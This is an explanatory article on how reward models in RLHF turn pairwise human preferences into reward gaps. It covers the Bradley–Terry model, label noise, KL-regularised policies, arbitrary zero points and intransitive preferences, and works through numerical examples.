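# What reward models learn from pairwise human preferences: preference strength and its distortion by label noise

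## How human comparisons become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. OpenAI used this method to build ChatGPT, and developers of most large chat assistants have since used some version of it.

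The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics involved. But each comparison records only which response the judge preferred. The reward model's outputs, however, lie on a continuous scale, and the difference between two of them is called the reward gap, written Δ. Researchers commonly interpret this gap as preference strength, meaning how much better the judge considers one response than the other. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines preference strength as this gap. Whether the gap actually measures how much better the judge considers a response depends on how people made their choices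 and how many of the recorded choices are wrong.

### One comparison

Liu and colleagues use a real example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name of Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's response.

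PRISM pairs responses from different models, but in the usual pipeline both responses come from the model that the developer is about to train. That model has already been pretrained on a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue text, and fine-tuned on example answers, which teaches it to respond to a question instead of continuing it. Because the model samples its words at random, it produces different responses to the same prompt, and these become the pairs.

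The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage, which used some 13,000 prompts, and compared responses to another 33,000. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses at once, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

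Some labelling screens include a scale for how much better the preferred response is. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Even there, the developers reduced each rating to a choice of one response over the other before fitting the reward model. The usual training record for the South African pair would contain only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, so it would be the same whether the person found the choice obvious or hesitated for a minute.

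### From choices to rewards

The reward model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of next-word probabilities. Its outputs for the two responses are r1 and r2. To fit these outputs to human choices, the developer needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks the first of two items is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strengths are 3 and 1, the judge has a 75% chance of picking the first item.

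Rewards are the logarithms of these strengths, so a response with reward r has strength e^r. Substituting that into the share gives

P(first chosen) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = σ(r1 − r2)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability: close to 0 for large negative numbers, exactly one half at 0, close to 1 for large positive ones. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

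The formula also gives the reward gap Δ from the probability of a choice. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds equal e^Δ, so their logarithm, the log-odds, equals Δ. The reward gap is therefore measured in log-odds.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of choosing the first response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
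| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of reward gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but adds less to the probability as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while widening it from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

Fitting the reward model means searching for the parameters under which the recorded choices were as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises a loss, a penalty averaged over all comparisons, which for a single comparison is

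−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small when the response the person chose has a much higher reward than the other, and large when the rejected response has the higher reward. If the two South African answers have equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the Ramaphosa answer's reward is 3 higher, and rises to 3.05 if the Zuma answer's reward is 3 higher.

Training adjusts the rewards in many small steps. The size of each comparison's adjustment is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the person did not make. If the person chose Ramaphosa over Zuma, that probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 95% when Zuma's is higher by 3, and 5% when Ramaphosa's is higher by 3. Because the probability never reaches zero, training on this comparison alone would widen the gap forever. Normally the gap stops growing because people sometimes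 choose the other way on similar pairs.

### From rewards to a policy

The last stage uses prompts but no further human comparisons. The model being trained is now called the policy, a reinforcement-learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (for years, usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less likely. InstructGPT used another 31,000 prompts for this stage.

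The developer does not chase reward alone. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The KL weight β sets how much the reward is reduced for a given divergence. With β at 0.1, a response that has become a hundred times as likely as under the starting model has about 0.46 deducted from its reward.

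*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. The second reason matters here because the comparisons cover responses like those the starting model tends to write. Far from those responses, the reward is an extrapolation that the policy can exploit.

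For any given reward and β, the best policy has a known formula, and Rafailov and colleagues used that formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss. In place of the reward, it uses β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. So DPO also has reward gaps, which are implied by the policy's probabilities.

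### Where the model came from

The idea began in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two stimuli, such as two weights, is comparing two internal impressions that vary at random from one occasion to the next. The person will therefore misjudge which weight is heavier quite often when the two are nearly equal, but hardly ever when they are very different.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version, the random-utility model. The judge perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the higher total. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances follow a bell curve. If they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, and are independent of each other, their difference follows the logistic curve, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry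 formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that formula in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Researchers later used models of the same family to describe how people choose between means of urban transport. The Elo rating in chess is a close relative that uses the difference between two players' points to predict who will win. A reward gap of 1 would be about 174 points on the Elo scale as most rating sites now compute it.

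Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the formula into reinforcement learning with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they also draw the chess analogy. They had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

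*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the route from there to language. It began with a 2019 project in which people picked the best of four continuations of a text, followed by summarisation, where people compared pairs, and then general question answering. InstructGPT made the gain hard to overlook, because labellers preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed within the year and was trained in nearly the same way.

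RLHF has since become one of several training stages. In Lambert's account of current practice, it is used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF covers style, tone and the many small things that make one answer better to read than another, which no automatic check can settle. Other language models now often make the comparisons instead of people, and the formula and the loss stay the same. How the leading developers mix human and model comparisons is not public.

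### Five things that go by the name of noise

Writers on preference data use the word "noise" for several different things, and the differences matter for what a reward gap can mean.

- Choice randomness is the variation that the Bradley–Terry model itself expects: at a gap of 1, a judge who makes no mistake at all still picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time.
- A flipped label is a record that reverses the choice the judge would properly have made, as when someone means to pick Ramaphosa and clicks on Zuma; the probability of this is the flip rate, ε.
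- A tie is a comparison in which the judge finds neither response better, as could easily happen if both named Ramaphosa in much the same words.
- A missed difference arises when one response really is better and the judge fails to notice, as someone who does not follow South African politics might.
- Disagreement between people means that each judge has a definite preference and the preferences conflict, say because one reader likes the caveat about checking a recent source and another finds it tiresome.

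Christiano and colleagues already treated some of these separately. They let people mark two clips as equally good, counting a tie as half a choice for each, and dropped pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers are right. They included this error rate because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better, whereas randomness in choice shrinks as the gap between the clips grows.

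Developers usually report agreement rates without making these distinctions, though any of the five could lower the rates. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear when it is tested on new human choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the same as the rate of agreement among the labellers themselves.

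*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from missed differences between summaries, which a colleague can point out, although people may also just give way in a discussion.

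Collecting more votes on the same pair does not always show how strongly people prefer one option. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the same project, one with a unanimous vote and one with a vote of eleven to eleven. The even vote could have come from 22 people who had no preference between the summaries, or from two opposing groups of eleven who were each quite sure of their answer.

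## Why only differences in reward matter

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) says that preference modelling focuses "not on absolute values but rather on the reward difference" between two responses, an idea it takes from Wang and colleagues. The argument for this has three premises: comparisons cannot reveal the level of the rewards, training only moves the two rewards in a pair relative to each other, and the best policy is the same at every level. All three follow from the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty. The level does matter in some common uses of reward models that these premises don't cover.

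### Comparisons cannot reveal the level

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a reward of 1 and the Zuma answer a reward of 0. The gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same gap and the same loss.

The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 100 to every response to the South African question and subtracting 40 from every response to a request for a poem would not change the loss on any comparison, because the two responses in a comparison always answer the same prompt. If x is the prompt and y is the response, the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well for any function c. Collecting more comparisons cannot determine c(x), since it cancels out of every one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and that nobody should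 read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Unlike the level of the rewards, their unit affects the predicted choices. Doubling the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0 raises the predicted probability of choosing Ramaphosa from 73% to 88%, a difference that can be detected with enough choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the random disturbance in a judge's perception always has the same spread, and this sets the unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead lets the spread vary between responses. Doubling all the rewards and all the spreads together then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons determine neither the level nor the unit. As a remedy, the paper proposes a second kind of label, which records whether a single response meets each of two fixed standards.

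### Training moves rewards apart, not up or down

The derivative of the loss −log σ(Δ) with respect to the reward gap Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). A training step on one comparison therefore pushes the chosen response's reward up in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ) and the rejected response's reward down by the same amount, so the loss does not push the pair's average reward in either direction. The average can still drift because the same network weights produce the rewards for all prompts.

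The factor 1 − σ(Δ), the predicted probability of the opposite choice, falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so the gradient on the gap is about 75 times smaller for a pair the model already separates by 5 than for a pair it cannot separate. Widening the gap from 5 to 8 lowers the loss by less than 0.007. The comparisons therefore provide much more information about whether a gap is large than about how large it is, which is a problem when using the gap to measure preference strength.

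Wang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a reward model only on the 10% of their comparisons with the largest estimated reward gaps. The training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on held-out comparisons rose. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. DPO's gradient contains the same factor, computed from the implied rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the language model could degenerate.

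### The best policy depends on the gap divided by β

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the expected reward for that prompt by c under every policy. It doesn't change the KL penalty, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The formula for the best policy shows the same thing in more detail. Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the starting model's. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another must not improve the objective. That is true only if r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than the rest, the policy could gain by making it more likely. Solving for π(y) gives

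π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the normaliser Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, Zuma 60% of the time and Ramaphosa 40% of the time. Their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The Zuma answer has a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the Ramaphosa answer has a weight of 0.4 × e² = 2.96. Z is their sum, 3.56, so the best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 83% of the time. If the rewards were 100 and 101, both weights and Z would be e²⁰⁰ times as large, and the result would still be 83%. Adding any constant c to both rewards multiplies the weights and Z by exp(c/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

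Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z altogether:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp(Δ/β)

In the example, the odds of Ramaphosa over Zuma start at 2 to 3. Training multiplies them by e², or 7.4, which makes them about 4.9 to 1.

Rewards enter this formula only through Δ/β, so doubling all the rewards and β together leaves the best policy unchanged. Doubling the rewards alone has the same effect as halving β, and would raise the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 83% to 97%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that the policy approaches putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward as β approaches zero, and approaches the starting model as β grows. The effect of a reward gap of 1 therefore depends on β. When β is 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

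Developers normally choose β by trial, so an error that scales every reward gap by the same factor need not do much harm, because a different β can compensate for it. But no single β can correct an error that shrinks some gaps more than others.

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which PPO only approximates from samples. If all the sampled rewards are near 100, each one pushes its response's probability up, and the difference between good and bad responses emerges only after averaging over many samples. This is one reason developers often shift rewards to an average of zero before PPO. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so fitting the reward gaps on one prompt can interfere with fitting those on another.

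With those qualifications, the premises establish that comparisons can reveal only the gap in reward between two responses to a prompt, and that the best policy depends only on such gaps. *ResponseRank* (2025) goes further and calls the learned differences meaningful representations of preference strength. That claim needs a separate argument about how people choose, because the gap could be the only quantity available and still measure something other than how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

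### Uses in which the level matters

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, list several uses of reward models and ask which would change if every reward for a given prompt shifted by the same constant. The table adds a few more uses.

| Use of the rewards | Effect of a different constant for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Comparing two policies' average rewards on the same prompts | None |
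| Finding the best policy for a given β | None |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts | Changes which responses stay |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass |
| Capping rewards at a fixed maximum | Can erase gaps |
| Taking the lowest reward from several models | Can change which response wins, if the models' constants differ |

Keeping the highest-scoring responses is a common way to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six public reward models each scored four responses per prompt, and the filter kept the top-scoring 30% across all prompts. The selected responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with an expected 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers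 then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the reward levels contained useful information, even though three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, which do not determine the level of reward. This is probably because a single network scores every prompt. If the network learns from comparisons on one prompt to give accurate responses higher rewards, it will tend to do the same on other prompts.

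This is an unreliable side effect, though. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could reflect a real difference in quality, since the responses in the two datasets came from different sources.

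If a developer caps rewards at 5 to guard against extreme values, rewards of 1 and 0 stay the same, but rewards of 101 and 100 both become 5. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that every non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to the unknown constant.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues nevertheless recommend a non-linear transformation, because raw rewards never show diminishing returns. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and prefer another to it 99.9% of the time. Their rewards differ by 2.3, so with β at 1 training multiplies the odds in favour of the second by ten, although a reader might barely notice the difference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the reward with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. This is the logarithm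 of the probability of beating the reference, and it reduces the factor of ten to 1.01. The unknown constant is in both r and r_ref, so it cancels. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transformations and likewise favours a bounded reward that rises quickly and then levels off. Its own method applies σ to a centred reward.

Developers also add the rewards from different models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The constants don't affect the comparison between responses, because they add up to another constant for the prompt. The models' relative units do matter, because a single β cannot rescale two models separately. A plain sum also lets a very high reward on one quality make up for a poor one on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities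 with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses. But if the two judgements are independent, the first response beats the reference on both qualities 81% of the time, and the second only 45% of the time. Adding the transformed rewards captures exactly this difference, but it requires a reference, and so a level, for each quality.

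Constants added to the rewards do cause problems when a developer trains several reward models and guards against one model's mistakes by taking the median or minimum of their rewards. If one model's rewards for a prompt are all 100 higher than another's, the minimum is always the second model's reward, so the first model can't guard against the second's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call such statistics meaningless unless the models share a zero point.

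### What a choice of zero point settles

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. This makes different models' rewards for the same prompt comparable. Rewards for different prompts are still not comparable, because two excellent answers to one question and two hopeless answers to another would both average zero.

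When rewards are measured relative to a reference, a reward of zero means as good as that reference. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference, so zero meant as harmless as a refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and used them to estimate the reward that 85% of its responses would fall below. A response with a helpfulness reward of zero was therefore good compared with the model's other responses to that prompt, but it could still be poor if the prompt was hard.

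DPO sets a zero point for its implied reward, which equals the original reward minus β log Z. A response has zero implied reward when the trained model is exactly as likely to produce it as the starting model was, whether the response is good or bad.

These conventions leave the gap between two responses to the same prompt unchanged, but they add no information about quality across prompts. That information has to come from labels other than within-prompt comparisons, such as ratings of single responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer's ratings with and without a term that tied each prompt's average reward to its average rating. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. The models without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%).

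## How one-or-the-other choices reveal the size of a difference

A label records only which of two responses a person preferred, yet the fitted reward model may give one pair a reward gap of 0.3 and another a gap of 3. The size of the gap comes from how often people choose the response that is usually less preferred.

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and eight choose the first. The odds are 8 to 2, so the reward gap that best fits the votes is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite gap.

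The gap settles at 1.39 because the upward and downward pushes balance there. At 1.39, the model predicts that 80% of people choose the first response, so each of the eight votes for it pushes the gap up by 0.2, and each of the two votes against it pushes the gap down by 0.8. Both total 1.6. In a unanimous vote, no votes push the gap down, so it never settles.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for eight votes to two runs from −0.2 to 2.9, which includes zero, or no preference. For 800 votes to 200, it runs from 1.2 to 1.5. Large gaps take even more votes to estimate, because votes for the less preferred option become rare.

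### Why randomness helps

The size of a reward difference can therefore be inferred only because choices are partly random. A judge who always picked the response with the higher reward would make the same choices whether three responses had rewards of 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 0.1 and 0, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this for tasks in which a judge compares sequences of actions. If the judge's choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model describes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. A judge who never errs reveals less, because even unlimited comparisons always leave the unit of reward undetermined, and in some tasks they show only the order of the rewards and which of them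 are zero.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why choice probabilities reveal the size of a difference in reward. Each reward gap corresponds to exactly one choice probability, so the probabilities give the difference between any two options, and the differences give every option's total reward up to an added constant. Skalse and colleagues can also determine the constant, but only because their judge may compare a sequence of actions with an empty one, whose reward is zero. This method doesn't carry over to language models, because none of their responses has a known reward of zero.

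Skalse and colleagues state two conditions for this result. Every pair must come up so often that its choice probability is known exactly, and the randomness in people's choices must have exactly the assumed form. The second condition matters most for large gaps. Suppose people choose one response over its rival 80% of the time and another over its rival 99.9% of the time. The second gap is 5.0 times the first under Bradley–Terry, but 3.7 times the first under Thurstone's bell curve. Few datasets have enough votes to show which curve is right. Even an exact choice probability measures how reliably people choose, which may differ from how much they care.

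### Why an order is not enough

A developer might not need to know how much better one response is than another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the good ones. On this view, the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several, and an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can also learn the ranking.

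Knowing the order of the responses is enough to pick the best of several. It is not enough to train a policy with a KL penalty, where the size of each gap determines how far the odds move, or to choose between actions with uncertain results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives either a win or −10, at even odds. If the win is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases the win ranks first, the safe result second and the loss last, so a judge who compares single outcomes without error makes the same choices. Those choices therefore can't show which action is better.

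A language model takes a similar gamble when it guesses. Suppose a model is asked who South Africa's president is. It can admit that it doesn't know, or it can guess, naming Ramaphosa half the time and Zuma half the time. Most people would probably rank the Ramaphosa answer first, the admission second and the Zuma answer last. The model should guess if people prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the admission by more than they prefer the admission to the Zuma answer.

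If people choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, their choices reveal how much the rewards differ, though measuring this may take a great many comparisons. On the scale of Knox and colleagues' example, people would pick the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win had a reward of 11, and about once in 8,000 if it had a reward of 9. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, people would choose the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and about a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

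Knox and colleagues propose another solution, in which people judge the decision instead of its result. A judge who knows the odds will prefer the risky action whenever the win is above 10, even when it happened to lose. Error-free choices then reveal the better action, if the judge can recognise a good decision.

### One label per pair

So far each pair has had many votes, but most pairs in real preference data have only one. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public "arenas", where people vote between the answers of two language models. One arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical dataset for reward modelling, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate reward for every response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

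The reward model avoids this problem by computing rewards from an embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and a response. Responses with similar embeddings get similar rewards, so a label on one pair also affects the reward gaps of other pairs. In the simplest version, which statisticians have used since 1973, the reward is a weighted sum of an item's features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimates of the choice probabilities also approach the true values as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly enough with the embedding.

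A dataset might contain 1,000 pairs of responses, each pair to a different prompt, in which the two responses differ only in that one advises checking a recent source. A different person judges each pair, and 730 of them choose the response with the advice. If the network represents the advice in the same way every time, the reward gap that best fits the labels is ln(730/270), or about 1, for every pair. Each pair has only one label, and the network learns that pair's gap almost entirely from the labels on the other 999.

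The opposite choices now come from different people on different prompts. Sun and colleagues show that this can lead to the same formula. In their derivation, each judge is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which judge sees the pair.

The accuracy of the gap depends on how well the network distinguishes pairs with strong preferences from pairs with weak ones. Suppose that in half of the 1,000 pairs the advice matters a lot and 95% of people would choose it, while in the other half only 51% would. A network that cannot distinguish the two halves fits the overall rate of 73% and gives every pair a gap of about 1. The true gaps are 2.9 and 0.04, so the shared gap is wrong for both halves. It is also lower than their average of 1.5.

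### When the model memorises labels

A large network can also make the opposite mistake by fitting each label separately. Each pair then has one vote for the chosen response and none for the other, and the reward gap that best fits such a result is infinite.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, work through a case with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, enough to estimate that gap well, but only one comparison of the first with the third. The first option has a 73% chance of winning that comparison and the third has a 27% chance. Whichever wins gets an infinite estimated lead over the other. If the third wins, a policy that simply maximises the learned reward will choose it, even though its true reward is 0.

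To stop the gaps from growing, developers may end training early, often after a single pass through the data. The loss on held-out comparisons can rise after that, as OpenAI's researchers noted when they built InstructGPT. Developers may instead regularise the model by adding a penalty on large rewards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a penalty when it scores groups of up to eight attempts by a coding agent from at most 20 comparisons per group.

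The table shows what such a penalty does to the best-fitting gap if it adds a constant c times Δ² to the total loss.

| Votes | No penalty | c = 0.0025 | c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| 1 to 0 | infinite | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 0 | infinite | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The penalty barely changes the estimated gap for the eight-to-two vote, because the two opposing votes already limit it. For a single vote, the developer's choice of c determines the size of the gap. With either value of c, a single vote produces a larger gap than the eight-to-two vote. A large estimated gap may therefore mean that people nearly always prefer one response, or that the model has memorised one person's choice.

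Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels during training. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way from a definite choice towards the probability the model currently predicts. Pairs with many comparisons still reach the right gap, while pairs with very few have little influence. This prevents infinite gaps, but a small gap can then reflect only a lack of data.

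A more direct remedy is to collect several judgements on each pair and record the proportion that favour each response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes language-model judges to state the probability that the second response is better, and rewards them for matching the actual distribution of preferences. This requires many more judgements per pair than most datasets have.

### Gaps have to add up

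When a reward model generalises from some pairs to others, it also relies on a rule that people's choices may break. It gives each response a single reward, so the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C must equal the gap between A and C. If 80% of people choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time. The model then predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, so 94% of people should choose A.

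Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and only 80% prefer A to C. The majority preferences still put the responses in a consistent order, but no three rewards can reproduce these percentages under the Bradley–Terry model. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum is always zero under Bradley–Terry, but here it is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39.

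Wills and colleagues square this sum and average it over random triples of responses. They prove that the average is zero exactly when some set of rewards can represent the preferences. They also show that the loss can exceed its theoretical minimum for two separate reasons. The network may be too simple to represent the best rewards, which a larger network can fix, or no set of rewards may be able to represent the preferences, which no network can fix as long as it gives each response one number. DPO has the same limit because its implied reward is also one number per response. Preferences like these can arise when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or when they pay attention to only part of each response.

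### What the fit recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what training produces when no set of rewards fits the preferences. It starts from the data instead of assuming that rewards exist. A dataset consists of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. For any two responses to a prompt, the dataset determines how often each wins when they are compared. These choice probabilities are all the preference information in the comparisons, whether or not the preferences come from a reward.

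Pukdee and colleagues then show that rewards can represent the probabilities exactly if the winning and losing responses in a comparison are independent of each other, given the prompt. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer makes up 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers, and the Zuma answer makes up 10% of the winners and 40% of the losers. Their rewards are ln 3 and ln 0.25, or 1.10 and −1.39. The gap is 2.48, which gives odds of 12 to 1. Multiplying the shares gives the same odds, since the Ramaphosa answer beats the Zuma answer in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of comparisons and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

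Developers can create this independence by using separate generators for good and bad responses. They break it when they make each winning response by editing the losing one, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign that Bradley–Terry may not fit. A more basic problem is that edited pairs are a poor source of preference strength if the edited version always counts as the winner, because there are no opposite choices to limit the estimated gap.

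Rewards can represent the choice probabilities whenever winners and losers in the dataset are independent, but this independence is not necessary. If rewards can represent the probabilities, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same probabilities, but winners and losers in the actual dataset may not be independent.

If no rewards fit exactly, training finds the closest ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The estimated gaps therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects as well as on what people prefer.

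With the three responses above, people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 80% of the time each, so all three log-odds are 1.39. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives A a lead of 0.97 over B and 1.94 over C. If A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the same preferences give A a lead of 0.73 over B and 1.47 over C.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and known rewards between −1 and 1. In one version, simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the researchers shifted the choice probabilities around loops of three items, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more often than the model predicts. Each item's extra wins and losses cancelled, so the closest-fitting rewards stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the rewards and in the predicted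 choice probabilities.

| Comparisons | Reward error, Bradley–Terry choices | Reward error, altered choices | Probability error, Bradley–Terry choices | Probability error, altered choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
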